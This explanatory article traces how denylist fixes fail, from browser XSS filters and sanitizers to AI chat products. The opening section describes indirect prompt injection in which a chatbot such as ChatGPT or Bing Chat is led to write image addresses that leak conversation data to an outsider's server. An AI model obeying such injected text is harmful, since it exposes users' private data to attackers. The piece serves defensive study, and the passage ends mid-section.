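# Denylist fixes for AI output rendering: what repeated patches and bypasses show

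## What is a denylist fix, and how can displaying an AI's answer leak data?

A denylist fix is a software repair that blocks particular inputs, forms or destinations known to cause harm and lets everything else through. Vendors of AI chat products have often used such fixes against one kind of data leak. Products like ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot turn a language model's text into a formatted page with links and pictures. To show a picture, the page requests it from a server, and the request can carry private data to whoever runs that server. Researchers described this leak publicly in the spring of 2023, and related leaks still turn up. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, November 2026) covered a flaw in ChatGPT's preview of web pages, now patched, that leaked chat data despite a restricted setting called Lockdown Mode.

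### Denylists and allowlists

A phone can screen calls with a denylist or an allowlist. A denylist (many security tools call it a blocklist) blocks the numbers of known nuisance callers that the owner has entered and lets every other number ring, so a nuisance caller can get through again from a new number. With an allowlist, the phone rings only for numbers in the owner's contacts. This blocks new nuisance numbers, but it also blocks a hospital calling from a number the owner never saved.

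A denylist allows anything its author didn't think of, while an allowlist blocks it, even if it's harmless. Blocking harmless things is a real problem for AI products. In OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell argue that a rigid list of approved websites produces frequent warnings, and that people who see too many learn to click through them without thinking.

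### How the leak works

Rendering means turning text or markup into a displayed page, including fetching its images. Language models usually format their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to indicate bold type, links and images. The chat product converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser displays the result. If the HTML refers to an image, the browser contacts the image's address without a click from the user.

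A web address can also contain data beyond a location. For example, the address of a search results page usually includes the search terms. When a visitor requests an address, the website receives everything written in it and commonly logs it.

Put together, these ordinary features give an outsider a way to collect private data:

1. Text from the outsider reaches the model, perhaps in a web page, an email or a shared document that the user wants summarized. The text contains an instruction, and the model follows it.
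2. The model writes an address on the outsider's server and includes private data in it, taken from the conversation or from files the model can read.
3. The display fetches the address. For an image this happens at once. For an ordinary link it happens when the user clicks.
4. The outsider's server logs the request, and the private data is in the log.

The attack starts with prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that an AI system reads as data but follows as an instruction. Microsoft (2025) calls this "indirect prompt injection" to distinguish it from cases where the user is the attacker. The attack ends in exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains public catalogues of software flaws and attack methods, lists this route as *LLM Response Rendering*.

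The browser leaks the data while working normally, because it fetches pictures that a page refers to. Inspecting the returned picture doesn't help, because the data was already sent with the request. The user may not notice anything, since the picture can be a single transparent pixel.

Data can also leave without an answer being displayed. Microsoft also lists tool calls, where the model uses another program to send the data directly, and covert channels, where the outsider learns something by observing whether the model used a tool. A rule about images on a page doesn't block either of these.

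### The first public accounts

Two people found the image leak in ChatGPT independently, a few days apart. In *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, Roman Samoilenko described an attack he had tested on the 14 March 2023 version of ChatGPT. A website added hidden text to whatever a visitor copied from it. If the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT without noticing the addition, ChatGPT's answer included a tiny invisible image whose address contained part of the conversation. The developer Simon Willison (2023) drew attention to the report on his blog on 14 April.

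Samoilenko reported that the injected text sometimes failed because ChatGPT's answers vary from one run to the next. He found it fairly easy to extract a user's earlier prompts or code, but very difficult to extract passwords or the secret keys that programs use to log in to services.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger came across the same behaviour in early April. His post *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023) describes an attack that didn't require the user to paste anything. Plugins, then a new feature, let ChatGPT read outside material such as web pages, so an instruction could arrive in a page that the user had only asked about. Rehberger also found the flaw in Microsoft's Bing Chat. *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, reports that a comment or an advertisement on a page was enough to take data from elsewhere on that page.

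Rehberger reported the Bing Chat flaw to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and on 15 June the company told him that a fix was in place. He reported the ChatGPT flaw to OpenAI on 9 April. After some discussion, OpenAI told him that rendering images was a feature and that it planned no changes. It introduced its first mitigation in December.

For the display, both men mainly suggested limiting when images can appear, rather than lengthening the list of things to block. Samoilenko thought OpenAI shouldn't let ChatGPT reply with Markdown images at all. Rehberger suggested making images a dedicated product feature, so that a picture would no longer appear just because the model had written the notation for one.

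### What a fix can target

A vendor can try to break the sequence at step one, by keeping the model from following the outsider's instruction, or at step three, by blocking the outgoing request. Microsoft does both. To protect the model, it marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's words, and it runs a classifier trained to detect known injections. Microsoft calls these defences probabilistic, meaning they make a successful attack less likely but can't rule one out. It describes reliable, rule-based detection of injections as an open research problem.

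Blocking the request can be deterministic, meaning that a given attack fails every time, whatever the model has written. This large advantage helps explain why so many fixes block the request. Willison sees three ingredients in these attacks (access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out) and considers the last generally the easiest to remove. But a denylist blocks only what is on it, so even one that works every time can leave other routes open.

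The history that follows is about the outgoing request. Blocking that request does not stop the injection, so a model that has followed an outsider's instruction may still mislead the user or take an unwanted action. OpenAI describes the same limit in its own safeguard, which covers private data leaking quietly through a URL but does not guarantee that a web page's content is trustworthy. Rehberger repeats the point in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

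One of several fixes aimed at the request is a sanitizer, code that removes or rewrites dangerous parts of content before display. Microsoft seems to have used a simple one in 2023 for Azure AI Playground, a site for trying out models. Judging from outside, Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* that the fix appeared to slightly alter an image's Markdown so that the display no longer recognized it. Such a rule misses images written in any other form the display accepts, though Rehberger reported no such gap in this case.

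A Content Security Policy (CSP) is an allowlist of the sources from which a web page may load scripts, images and other resources. The browser refuses to load them from anywhere else, regardless of how the model wrote the image. After Microsoft's fix, Rehberger saw a new CSP in Bing Chat that listed a few Microsoft addresses. *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), from the web standards body W3C, describes CSP as an extra layer of defence against injected content and says that developers shouldn't treat it as the first.

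A URL provenance check permits a fetch based on where the exact address came from, rather than whether its domain is trusted. OpenAI uses such a check to let its AI agents load an address automatically if an independent web crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already seen that address in public. An architectural redesign removes or confines the capability an attack needs, whatever form the attack takes. Samoilenko's proposal would be an example, because a product that never renders images from a model's answer can't leak data by rendering them.

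### The patch-and-bypass cycle

Web developers faced a similar problem long before chatbots. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker's script runs inside a page that the user trusts. *Cross-site scripting (XSS)*, a page in MDN's reference for web developers, gives two conditions for it: a site accepts input that an attacker could have written, and it puts that input into a page without making sure that the browser won't run it as code. The image leak is similar, with the model's answer as the untrusted input, but it doesn't need a script, so removing every script from a chatbot's answer wouldn't stop it.

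Filters against XSS led to a pattern of repeated patches and bypasses, which Steve Christey (2006) described on two security mailing lists in *Blacklist defenses as a breeding ground for vulnerability variants*. Christey was responding to the work of David Litchfield, a researcher who had been reporting flaws in an Oracle product. Each time Oracle changed its denylist, Litchfield found another way around it. Christey then made up a "Product X" to show the general pattern.

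Product X's vendor starts by removing script tags, the usual markup for a script. The attacker then hides a script in the address of an image. The vendor blocks addresses that are marked as scripts, so the attacker writes the marking in a different encoding. When the vendor accounts for encodings, the attacker gets past the filter with an oddly placed line break. The fourth patch is a small allowlist that permits only ordinary web addresses for images. This protects only the image's address, so the attacker moves to another property of the same image, and later to a different tag. With the seventh patch, the vendor stops listing what to block and checks all input against a short list of permitted tags and attributes. Christey concluded that vendors who rely on denylists risk being "henpecked by attack variants" until they are "forced to use whitelists".

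This is a patch-and-bypass cycle, in which a vendor fixes a flaw, someone finds a new route to the same harm, and the vendor issues another fix. A series of unrelated bugs in one product doesn't count. Christey's seven steps are an illustration, so they can't show how often real products go through such a cycle or how long it lasts.

### The standard entry for incomplete lists

In July 2006, a few months after Christey's post, the weakness got an entry in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software and hardware insecure. The entry, *CWE-184*, cites him. Its title was "Incomplete Blacklist" until 2020 and is now "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs". It applies when a product's protection relies on a list of inputs, or properties of inputs, that it must reject or neutralize, and the list is incomplete.

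The examples in the entry are often very small omissions. One web application filtered addresses beginning with "http" and "https" but not "ftp", an older way of transferring files. More recently, software for generating text with language models left the backslash, which Windows uses to separate folders, off its list, and attackers could delete files as a result. None of the examples involves displaying a chatbot's answer, but the definition is broad enough to cover it, since the destination of an image is a property of the input.

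MITRE gives two reasons why these lists stay incomplete. Developers tend to list the best-known bad inputs, sometimes as a quick fix instead of addressing the root cause. The same character can also be encoded in many ways, which different programs may interpret differently, so a particular browser can act on an input that the filter doesn't recognize. MITRE advises using denylists only to detect suspicious activity and relying on other mechanisms, such as allowlists, for protection.

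### A coding error or a rule that is too narrow

A bypass shows that a fix failed, but not why. One of MITRE's examples is a few lines of code meant to stop XSS by deleting the word "script" wherever it occurs. The code looks only for lower-case letters, so "SCRIPT" gets through. This is a coding error that a programmer can correct quickly, because the rule is right and the code just doesn't follow it. Product X's first patch failed because its rule was incomplete. The rule covered script tags but not images, so even flawless code would have missed the script in the image's address.

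One way to tell a coding error from a rule that is too narrow is to ask whether the bypass would still work if the code carried out the rule perfectly. If so, the rule was too narrow, and implementing it better won't help. Otherwise, the code was at fault. The CWE number doesn't distinguish the two, because MITRE files both under CWE-184 and notes that the weakness can arise during either design or implementation.

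Applying this test requires knowing the rule, and outsiders often don't know it. When OpenAI introduced its first ChatGPT fix in December 2023, Rehberger found that the iPhone app didn't have it, which is clearly a gap in coverage. He also found that the web version still loaded some images from his test server while blocking others with nearly identical addresses. He wrote in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* that he couldn't tell why, because OpenAI hadn't published its criteria.

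## What happened when browsers and websites tried to filter out bad scripts?

Websites were the first to try filtering out malicious scripts, and browser makers later built their own filters. Researchers kept finding ways past both. Microsoft dropped the filter from its Edge browser in 2018 and Google dropped Chrome's in 2019, partly because the filters had created security holes in otherwise safe sites.

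### The MySpace worm

MySpace's filter had a gap similar to the one in Christey's hypothetical Product X. MySpace, then the most popular social network, let people decorate their profiles with HTML. A script in a profile would run in the browser of anyone who viewed it, so MySpace tried to filter scripts out. On 4 October 2005, a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, got past the filter. According to *XSS Worms & Viruses* (2007), it altered more than a million profiles overnight and was the first major worm to spread through XSS.

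Samy Kamkar, who wrote the worm, published an explanation of it after MySpace had closed the hole. It appears in Alibaba Cloud's *Technical explanation of The MySpace Worm*. MySpace seemed to accept only a few tags, including those for links and images. It also blocked links that contained scripts, and attributes that run a script when the user clicks something. But it allowed style rules, which normally set things like colours and fonts, and some browsers would run scripts placed in them.

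MySpace had a short allowlist of tags and a denylist for what went inside them. The denylist was written on the assumption that style rules couldn't contain a script. Even a flawless implementation would have left this gap, because the rule itself was too narrow.

MySpace could only filter style rules more strictly, but a browser maker could stop its browser from running any scripts in them. Microsoft later did this in part, announcing in *IE8 Security Part VI* that Internet Explorer 8 would drop one way of writing scripts in style rules, which attackers often used to evade websites' filters. Microsoft kept the feature in the modes that displayed older pages.

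An allowlist might not have prevented every attack on MySpace. A researcher known as kuza55 later got past the site's filter with a "fragmentation" attack, in which pieces of text that look harmless separately combine into a script. In Dark Reading's *MySpace Hacker*, he called MySpace's fix "near-sighted" because it seemed to cover only the example he had published. Other experts blamed denylists, and he agreed they were a bad idea, but he didn't see how an allowlist would have helped against this attack. He recommended that filters reject unfinished tags.

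### Microsoft puts a filter in the browser

A fix at MySpace protected only MySpace's users. By 2008, public archives listed tens of thousands of XSS flaws on other sites, and many owners had not fixed theirs. A filter in the browser could protect people on all of these sites at once.

Microsoft announced such a filter for Internet Explorer 8 in July 2008. Its designer, David Ross, explained in *IE8 Security Part IV* that it targeted reflected XSS, which is one of three main kinds:

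- In reflected XSS, the attacker puts a script in a request, usually by getting the user to follow a specially written link. The site then repeats part of the request in the page it sends back, as a search page does when it displays the search terms.
- In stored XSS, the site saves the attacker's script and sends it to later visitors. The MySpace worm worked this way.
- In DOM-based XSS, the page's own scripts mishandle data inside the browser, for example by treating part of the web address as code. (The DOM is the browser's internal model of a page.)

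A browser can check for reflected XSS because the same script appears in the outgoing request and in the returned page. Microsoft's *IE 8 XSS Filter Architecture / Implementation* (2008) describes a two-stage check. The filter first compared the request with a set of patterns typical of attacks. If one matched, the filter searched the returned page for the same text, allowing for small changes the website might have made. If it found the text, it altered a character or two so that the browser no longer recognized a script. The browser then displayed the rest of the page.

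The patterns in the first stage were a denylist, and Microsoft was extending it before the browser's final release. *XSS Filter Improvements in IE8 RC1* (Ross, 2009) lists fixes for two gaps that the researcher Gareth Heyes found. One was an HTML element that the filter did not cover, and the other was an attribute that did the same job as one the filter already handled.

Microsoft deliberately accepted some gaps in its filter, which Ross wrote "is not, and will never be, an XSS panacea". He reasoned that if the filter broke websites, people would turn it off and get no protection. The filter therefore ran mainly when the user moved from one site to another, and it didn't cover text inserted directly into an existing script.

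Russ McRee, also at Microsoft, made a less careful claim in *Statistical Validation of the IE8 XSS Filter*. He wrote that the filter would deter 70% of the possible threats to users. That figure came from a report on the share of website vulnerabilities that were XSS of any kind, which didn't measure how many attacks the filter stopped.

### How Chrome's XSS Auditor worked

Google released its filter, the XSS Auditor, with Chrome 4 in January 2010. Its designers, Bates, Barth and Jackson, explained it in *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (2010), which also criticized the existing filters. They could get past Internet Explorer's filter by writing an attack in a character encoding that the browser understood but the filter didn't decode. They considered this a design error because the filter examined a page's raw text before the browser had interpreted it.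 The filter therefore had to predict what the browser would treat as a script, and an attack could get through whenever the prediction was wrong.

They placed the Auditor later in the process. A browser's HTML parser works out the structure of a page and hands any scripts to the JavaScript engine, which runs them. The Auditor sat between the two, where it could see what the browser had actually identified as a script. In the version that Chromium's *XSS Auditor* page describes, the check worked roughly like this:

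1. The Auditor looked in the request for any of four punctuation marks that HTML uses around tags and values. If it found none, it skipped the costly checks.
2. As the browser parsed the page, the Auditor picked out scripts and any attributes that could run or load one.
3. It searched for each of these in the request.
4. If it found a match, it assumed that the script had come from the request and stopped it from running.

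This matching could work only for reflected XSS. When a user opens a page that contains a stored script, the request contains no script, so the Auditor has nothing to match. In DOM-based XSS, the page's own code can pass an attacker's text directly to the JavaScript engine, bypassing the parser and therefore the Auditor. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, placed stored and DOM-based XSS outside the Auditor's scope.

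Bates and colleagues also considered filters that let an attacker's script run but try to stop it from sending data out. They rejected these filters because ordinary websites send data to other sites all the time, which makes a malicious transfer hard to recognize. A script can also leave the data on the trusted site itself, for instance in a message to the attacker's account there, for the attacker to read later.

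To estimate the Auditor's coverage, the researchers took 330 flaws at random from a public archive and confirmed that 145 were reflected XSS flaws that were still open. The Auditor's design covered 96.5% of these. The researchers classified the flaws without attacking them, so this figure describes what the Auditor was meant to block. They warned that the archive was biased towards flaws that were easy to find.

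Bates and colleagues expected researchers to find more bypasses, but they thought these would be implementation errors, which Google could fix through Chrome's automatic updates.

### The 2014 bypass study

Four years later, Lekies, Stock and Johns presented results at the Black Hat security conference that suggested otherwise. In *A tale of the weaknesses of current client-side XSS filtering*, they described 17 flaws they had found in the Auditor and tested how much the flaws mattered on real websites.

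The researchers modified Chromium to mark every character that an attacker could control and follow it through a page's code, a technique called taint tracking. They found 1,602 DOM-based XSS flaws on 958 domains among the 10,000 most popular websites. Because taint tracking showed exactly where an attacker's text would end up, a program could generate an attack that fitted both the website's flaw and a weakness in the Auditor. The generated attacks got past the Auditor for 73% of the flaws. They succeeded at the first try on 81% of the domains.

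In a longer version of the study (*Precise client-side protection against DOM-based Cross-Site Scripting*), Stock, Lekies and colleagues also report that the Auditor protected users on only 183 of the 958 domains.

The Auditor was meant to stop reflected XSS, and these figures don't measure how often it failed to do so. Lekies and colleagues acknowledged this. They believed most of their bypasses would also apply to reflected XSS, but left that for later work.

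The reasons for the bypasses matter more here than the percentages. Thirteen of them exploited the way the Auditor compared text, which depended on several assumptions:

- The Auditor assumed that an attacker must supply a complete tag or attribute. Many pages already contain the tag and add a visitor's text to it.
- It assumed that the attack arrives in one piece. A page can join two pieces of input with its own text between them, and the resulting script then appears nowhere in the request.
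- It assumed that the website leaves the text unchanged. If the site altered even one character, the match could fail.

These gaps came from the rule itself, which was to look for the page's script in the request, so even flawless code would have left them open. The prediction that errors would be patchable was therefore too optimistic, although Bates and colleagues had said from the start that they didn't cover attacks split across several places. Lekies and colleagues thought Google could probably fix some of the flaws, but called matching text "inherently imprecise".

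Google left at least one gap deliberately. It had stopped checking HTML fragments that a page's scripts add later, because the check slowed down some sites.

Stock and colleagues proposed a different design based on taint tracking. Their browser tracked which characters an attacker could control and kept them from becoming working code, whatever form the attack took. It stopped every attack they generated. It also ran 7% to 17% slower and interfered with a feature on 1.8% of the sites they visited, though about half of those features were exploitable. They recommended using it alongside the Auditor, since a browser can't track data through a website's server.

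### How the filters harmed safe sites

A bypass leaves users about as exposed as they would be with no filter. Some of the filters' other failures left them worse off.

Internet Explorer's filter could create XSS on a page that had none. The filter altered characters, and changing one character can change how a browser reads everything after it, turning harmless text into code. Ross had warned of this in 2008, and Microsoft tried to choose characters that were safe to alter. The researchers David Lindsay and Eduardo Vela Nava found a case that Microsoft had missed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers reveal Internet Explorer 8 XSS filtering flaw* listed Google, Wikipedia, Twitter and Microsoft's Bing among the sites that attackers could have compromised in this way.

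Microsoft released fixes for Internet Explorer's XSS filter in January and March 2010 and scheduled another for June. Ross (2010) argued in *Guidance on Internet Explorer XSS Filter* that the filter's protection from a large class of attacks outweighed its risks in most cases. But Bates and colleagues reported that Google, YouTube and Blogger were disabling the filter on their pages.

Attackers could also use a filter to disable a script that belonged on the page. This kind of filter checks only whether the same text appears in the request and in the page. If an attacker copies one of the page's own scripts into a link, the filter treats the original as injected and disables it. The disabled script might be one the site needs for security, such as code that stops other sites from displaying the page inside a frame. Bates and colleagues acknowledged that the Auditor had this weakness too.

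Other false alarms happened without an attacker. An early version of the Auditor broke Facebook's chat, which loaded a script from an address given in the request. Facebook checked that the address was its own, but the Auditor couldn't detect that check. The designers fixed this by no longer covering that kind of injection, which left a new gap in the filter. They considered the gap acceptable because none of the 145 flaws they had examined was of that kind. By 2011 Adam Barth, one of the designers, was writing in *XSSAuditor should have fewer false negatives* that the resulting filter raised very few false alarms but missed a number of attacks.

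The filters could also leak information. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a page that only the victim can open contains a certain piece of code. The attacker has the victim's browser request the page with a guess at the code in the address. If the guess matches, the filter reacts, and the attacker may be able to detect the reaction from outside. By repeating this with different guesses, the attacker can work out part of a page that the browser is supposed to keep private. Chromium described the attack as limited to pages that met certain criteria, and said it had fixed most of the known ways to detect a reaction.

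### From filtering to blocking and back

When a filter suspects an attack, it can either disable the suspicious script and display the rest of the page or block the entire page. Google tried both approaches, and neither was safe.

At first, the Auditor disabled only the suspicious script, which let attackers switch off scripts that a page needed. To prevent this, Google made blocking the whole page the default in Chrome 57. But a blocked page is easier to detect from outside than a page with one script missing, and researchers showed how to use blocking to extract information. Google went back to disabling individual scripts in Chrome 74, released in 2019.

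The return to the old mode brought the earlier attacks back. In The Daily Swig's *Researcher demonstrates how filter-by-default can introduce further problems for user security*, the researcher terjanq described using the Auditor to disable a script that a test site relied on for protection, and then running his own. He said the problem had been known for years but many people seemed to have forgotten it. He added that the change hadn't even stopped all the leaks.

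A longer list of bad scripts couldn't have ended this cycle of patches and bypasses, because the XSS Auditor couldn't determine whether a script came from the request or was already on the page. Attackers could therefore use either of its responses, removing the script or blocking the page, against a safe site.

### Why Microsoft and Google removed their filters

A coding error led Microsoft to remove Edge's XSS filter, as Eric Lawrence of Microsoft explains in *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* on his blog, text/plain. The April 2018 update of Windows 10 gave Edge a new system for downloading pages, and the change accidentally reversed one of the filter's checks. The filter began to examine navigation within a site and ignore navigation between sites, which it was meant to examine. While working on the bug, Lawrence's team concluded that the filter's drawbacks had long outweighed its benefits,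 and Microsoft removed it in the October 2018 update.

Lawrence counted four classes of XSS, of which a browser filter could address only one. He also mentioned that filters needed constant updates, took processing time and harmed safe sites. Firefox had never had a built-in filter.

The argument took longer at Google. In *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack* (2019), security researcher Frederik Braun wrote that Google's security team had suggested retiring the Auditor, but Chrome's own security team had dismissed the idea. Braun called for its complete removal. He cited 2017 research in which the Auditor was easy to bypass in 13 of 16 JavaScript frameworks, the ready-made code that many sites are built on.

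On 15 July 2019 the Google engineer Thomas Sepez announced the removal in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*. He gave five reasons:

- "Bypasses abound."
- The Auditor stopped some legitimate sites from working.
- There was nothing good to do after detecting an attack.
- The Auditor leaked information between sites.
- Fixing all of the leaks had proved difficult.

Google disabled the Auditor in August and removed it in Chrome 78. The official notice, Joe Medley's *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 78*, lists only two of the reasons: the information leaks and the well-known bypasses.

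Apple kept the Auditor in WebKit, the engine behind its Safari browser, for two more years. In *Intent to Remove*, from September 2021, Apple's Brent Fulgham called it "a great idea in its day" but said its upkeep now far outweighed its "small (perhaps nonexistent) benefit". He noted that other browser makers had moved to newer defences such as CSP.

### Was an imperfect safety net worth having?

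The people who built these filters had a reasonable case. A filter that blocks the most common attacks makes attackers work harder and gives some protection to people using sites that nobody will ever repair. The builders knew that determined attackers would get through, and they didn't offer the filters as a security boundary, meaning a barrier that others can rely on. Bates and colleagues called browser filters a second line of defence and told web developers not to depend on them. According to the launch announcement quoted in Security Boulevard's *Goodbye XSS Auditor* (2019), Chrome's developers already knew of a few bypasses but thought the filter useful enough to turn on for everyone.

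Chromium asked researchers to report bypasses of Chrome's Auditor as functional problems and didn't consider them security bugs. This was consistent with the view that the Auditor wasn't a security boundary. Microsoft was less consistent. The Japanese security company MBSD (2016) noted that Microsoft seemed to have acknowledged some bypasses of its filter as vulnerabilities.

But a filter used as a safety net makes attacks harder only while bypasses are hard to find. Lawrence pointed out that attackers could test an attack against the filter before using it. Once someone found a bypass, others could copy it, and it could keep working for weeks or months until the next browser release. Barth had warned in 2011 that missed attacks cancelled some of the filter's benefit. WebKit's developers eventually closed his report as "won't fix".

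The policy also depended on web developers understanding that the filter wasn't a security boundary, and some of them didn't. By 2018, Vela Nava, a senior security engineer at Google whom Chrome's developers had thanked in 2010 for helping with the Auditor, was arguing for its removal. *Google plans to remove XSS Auditor used for detecting XSS vulnerabilities* (Security Boulevard, 2019) quotes him on how hard it was to explain to developers why they should fix a bug when the browser reported that it had stopped the attack. Ten years earlier, an anonymous reader had predicted in a comment under Ross's announcement that programmers would use the filter as an excuse not to learn secure programming.

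Vela Nava also said that Google had found no evidence that the Auditor stopped any XSS. Over three months, his team looked at every internal XSS bug that had triggered the Auditor and found a bypass for each. This is strong evidence against relying on the Auditor as a security boundary, but weaker evidence against keeping it as a safety net, because Google's experts are much better at finding bypasses than most attackers and the survey didn't count attacks that failed.

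Keeping the Auditor might have been defensible if bypasses had been its only problem. The damage to safe sites is harder to excuse, because the filter exposed their users to a new risk when there was no flaw to protect them from. Mike West, one of the Chrome developers who approved the removal, wrote "I wish we could have made this work" and gave the information leaks as the reason for removing it.

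## Did allowlists end the cycle on the web?

Allowlists made XSS harder, but they didn't end the cycle of patches and bypasses. Sanitizers that permit only listed elements stopped the simplest attacks, which used tags that a denylist's author forgot. Researchers then found ways past those sanitizers and past lists of trusted servers. Google, which has published the best evidence of a fall in XSS, used allowlists but also changed its software so that ordinary text can't easily become code.

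An allowlist of forms, such as a sanitizer's, limits which tags and attributes content may contain. An allowlist of destinations, such as a basic CSP, limits which servers a page may load resources from. Removing a capability goes further by preventing the page from doing something dangerous, such as running text as a script, whatever the text looks like and wherever it came from.

### DOMPurify, an allowlist of forms

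Some websites can't strip all the markup from what strangers send them. A webmail service, for example, has to display emails with bold text, tables and links, so it needs a sanitizer.

Mario Heiderich, the founder of the Berlin security company Cure53, maintains DOMPurify, a popular sanitizer. A website gives it HTML, and the library removes every tag and attribute that isn't on its allowlist. It normally returns the result as text, which the website then puts on the page. According to its documentation, the default allowlist covers HTML, SVG for drawings, and MathML for mathematical formulas.

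An allowlist like this works only if the sanitizer and the browser parse the text the same way. HTML makes that difficult because browsers try to display every page, even one full of mistakes. A browser closes tags left open, moves some misplaced elements and drops others. The parsing rules can also change partway through a page, so a tag inside a MathML formula may be parsed differently from the same tag in a paragraph.

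### Mutation XSS

In mutation XSS, text is harmless when a sanitizer checks it but becomes a script when the browser processes it. The first known case began in 2006 with an ordinary bug report about a browser's print preview. A year later, the researcher Hasegawa showed that the browser changed the quotation marks around some values when it rewrote the page, and that an attacker could exploit this.

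In 2013, *mXSS Attacks*, by Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues, described six more kinds of mutation and showed that the problem, which had looked like a coding error in one browser, affected Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome. Each browser tidied HTML in its own way to save processing time. If a page's script read the tidied HTML and inserted it again, its meaning could change.

Webmail was particularly exposed. Opening a malicious email might do nothing, but clicking "Reply" usually copied the message into the editor in a way that could run the script. Nearly all webmail products were vulnerable, including Yahoo! Mail and Microsoft's Hotmail. The attacks also got past every sanitizer the researchers tested, as well as Chrome's XSS Auditor and Internet Explorer's filter.

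Adding or removing entries on the sanitizers' lists would not have fixed this, because the sanitizers were built on the false assumption that the browser would display the same HTML the sanitizer had approved. Still, Heiderich and colleagues wrote that good sanitizers had become almost impossible to get past with ordinary HTML and scripts. That is an improvement on the MySpace filter, which an attacker could beat by putting a script in a style rule.

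Some sanitizer developers responded with fixes, but the researchers mainly worked to get browser makers to stop the mutations. Several browsers changed their behaviour as a result.

### When the sanitizer and the browser disagree

Fixing the browsers didn't solve the whole problem, because a sanitizer can also misread HTML on its own. Most sanitizers work in the same way:

1. The sanitizer parses the text into a tree of elements.
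2. It removes everything that its rules don't permit.
3. It writes the tree back out as text.
4. The browser parses that text into a new tree and displays it.

The sanitizer checks a different tree from the one the user gets. If the sanitizer doesn't account for the special rules the browser applies inside a formula, it may treat a passage there as harmless plain text and leave it alone. The browser may parse tags in the same passage and run a script.

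In *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024), Klein and Johns measured how common these disagreements are. They wrote a program that generates hard-to-parse HTML, ran that HTML through 11 sanitizers written in five programming languages, and opened the sanitized output in the major browsers. They bypassed all but two of the sanitizers. Each test started with a basic attack that any sanitizer should recognize, so the bypasses came from misreading the HTML rather than from gaps in a list.

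The slides for Klein's talk on the study, *Parse Me Baby One More Time*, report 16 new bypasses, two of them in DOMPurify. On average, the sanitizers' reading of the test HTML was less than 60% similar to the browsers'. All 11 sanitizers also damaged harmless content. Klein found a related flaw in HotCRP, a site that academic conferences use to review papers. Several major security conferences share its login system, and an attacker could have used the flaw to log visitors out and capture their passwords when they logged back in.

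Better parsing would fix many of these bugs but probably not all. Chrome and Firefox parse some HTML differently, and the meaning of text can also depend on where the website puts it on the page. A sanitizer on a web server has no information about which browser will display its output or where the output will go. Klein concluded that a perfectly accurate sanitizer is impossible. A sanitizer can still be safe if it removes more than it needs to, and two of the 11 were not bypassed.

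DOMPurify usually runs in the user's browser and can use the browser's own parser. This avoids some of the disagreements, but the browser still has to parse the text again after DOMPurify cleans it.

### How DOMPurify's developers responded

People working on DOMPurify have fixed individual bypasses and also tried to close whole classes of them. Securitum's *Helping secure DOMPurify* is by a researcher who had published two bypasses of the library within about a year. Both used mutation, and one relied on confusion between HTML and the formats that can be embedded in it. The researcher then proposed a change to DOMPurify meant to "kill an entire class of bypasses".

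Other bypasses followed. For example, DOMPurify's developers limited how deeply elements could be nested, but according to a 2024 advisory, specially nested HTML could get past the limit. Heiderich opened his 2021 Swiss Cyber Storm talk, *mXSS in 2021*, by asking why mutation XSS had been a problem, still was one and would continue to be.

By November 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Dompurify package* listed 21 entries for that year. Two of the titles describe the flaw as an incomplete fix of an earlier one. Most of the flaws affect optional features, so the risk to most websites is lower than it looks. Seven involve a mode that cleans part of a live page directly instead of returning clean text. A popular library also attracts a lot of scrutiny, so the number of advisories is a poor measure of how dangerous it is to use.

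Two of the 2026 entries show that an allowlist sanitizer can still rely on a denylist. Browsers treat the contents of certain elements as raw text, and sanitized HTML can become dangerous if a website places it inside one of them. DOMPurify had a short list of these elements to watch for, but it omitted one, which the developers added in version 3.2.7. *CVE-2026-0540* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, records that the list still lacked five others, which the developers added in version 3.3.2. INCIBE rates this second flaw as medium severity.

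GitLab's *GHSA-h8r8-wccr-v5f2* (2026) describes a similar case, in which HTML that was safe when DOMPurify returned it became a script once a website inserted it into a different kind of element. DOMPurify's documentation warns that changing HTML after sanitizing it can easily undo the protection.

### CSP, an allowlist of destinations

A sanitizer is meant to keep an attacker's script off the page, while a Content Security Policy (CSP) limits the damage if one gets there anyway. A traditional CSP blocks scripts from servers that aren't on the website's allowlist. It also blocks scripts written directly into the page, unless the website makes an exception.

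In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, all at Google, checked how well this worked in practice. They searched an index of about 106 billion web addresses and found policies on roughly 1.7 million hosts. Many of these hosts used identical policies, including more than 600,000 small shops on Alibaba, so the researchers counted each distinct policy once, which left 26,011. They then checked automatically whether an attacker who could already insert markup into a page could get a script past its policy.

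| Policies | Number | Easily bypassed | Trust an unsafe host |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% | 75.81% |
| Policies meant to stop XSS | 22,425 | 94.68% | 79.17% |
| Strict policies | 2,437 | 51.05% | 41.65% |

Lists of trusted servers account for only part of the study's 94.72% figure. Of the policies meant to stop XSS, 87.63% allowed scripts written directly into the page, which essentially turns the protection off. The researchers suggested that many of these sites would have had to rewrite large parts of their code to do without such scripts.

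The strict policies are a better test of the lists themselves, because they didn't contain obvious mistakes like this one. Even so, more than 40% of them trusted at least one server that an attacker could use. Weichselbaum and colleagues thought the true share was higher, since their program looked for only some kinds of bypass.

### Why lists of trusted servers failed

CSP lists depended on the assumption that a trusted server offers only safe scripts. The researchers found three common features that make this false:

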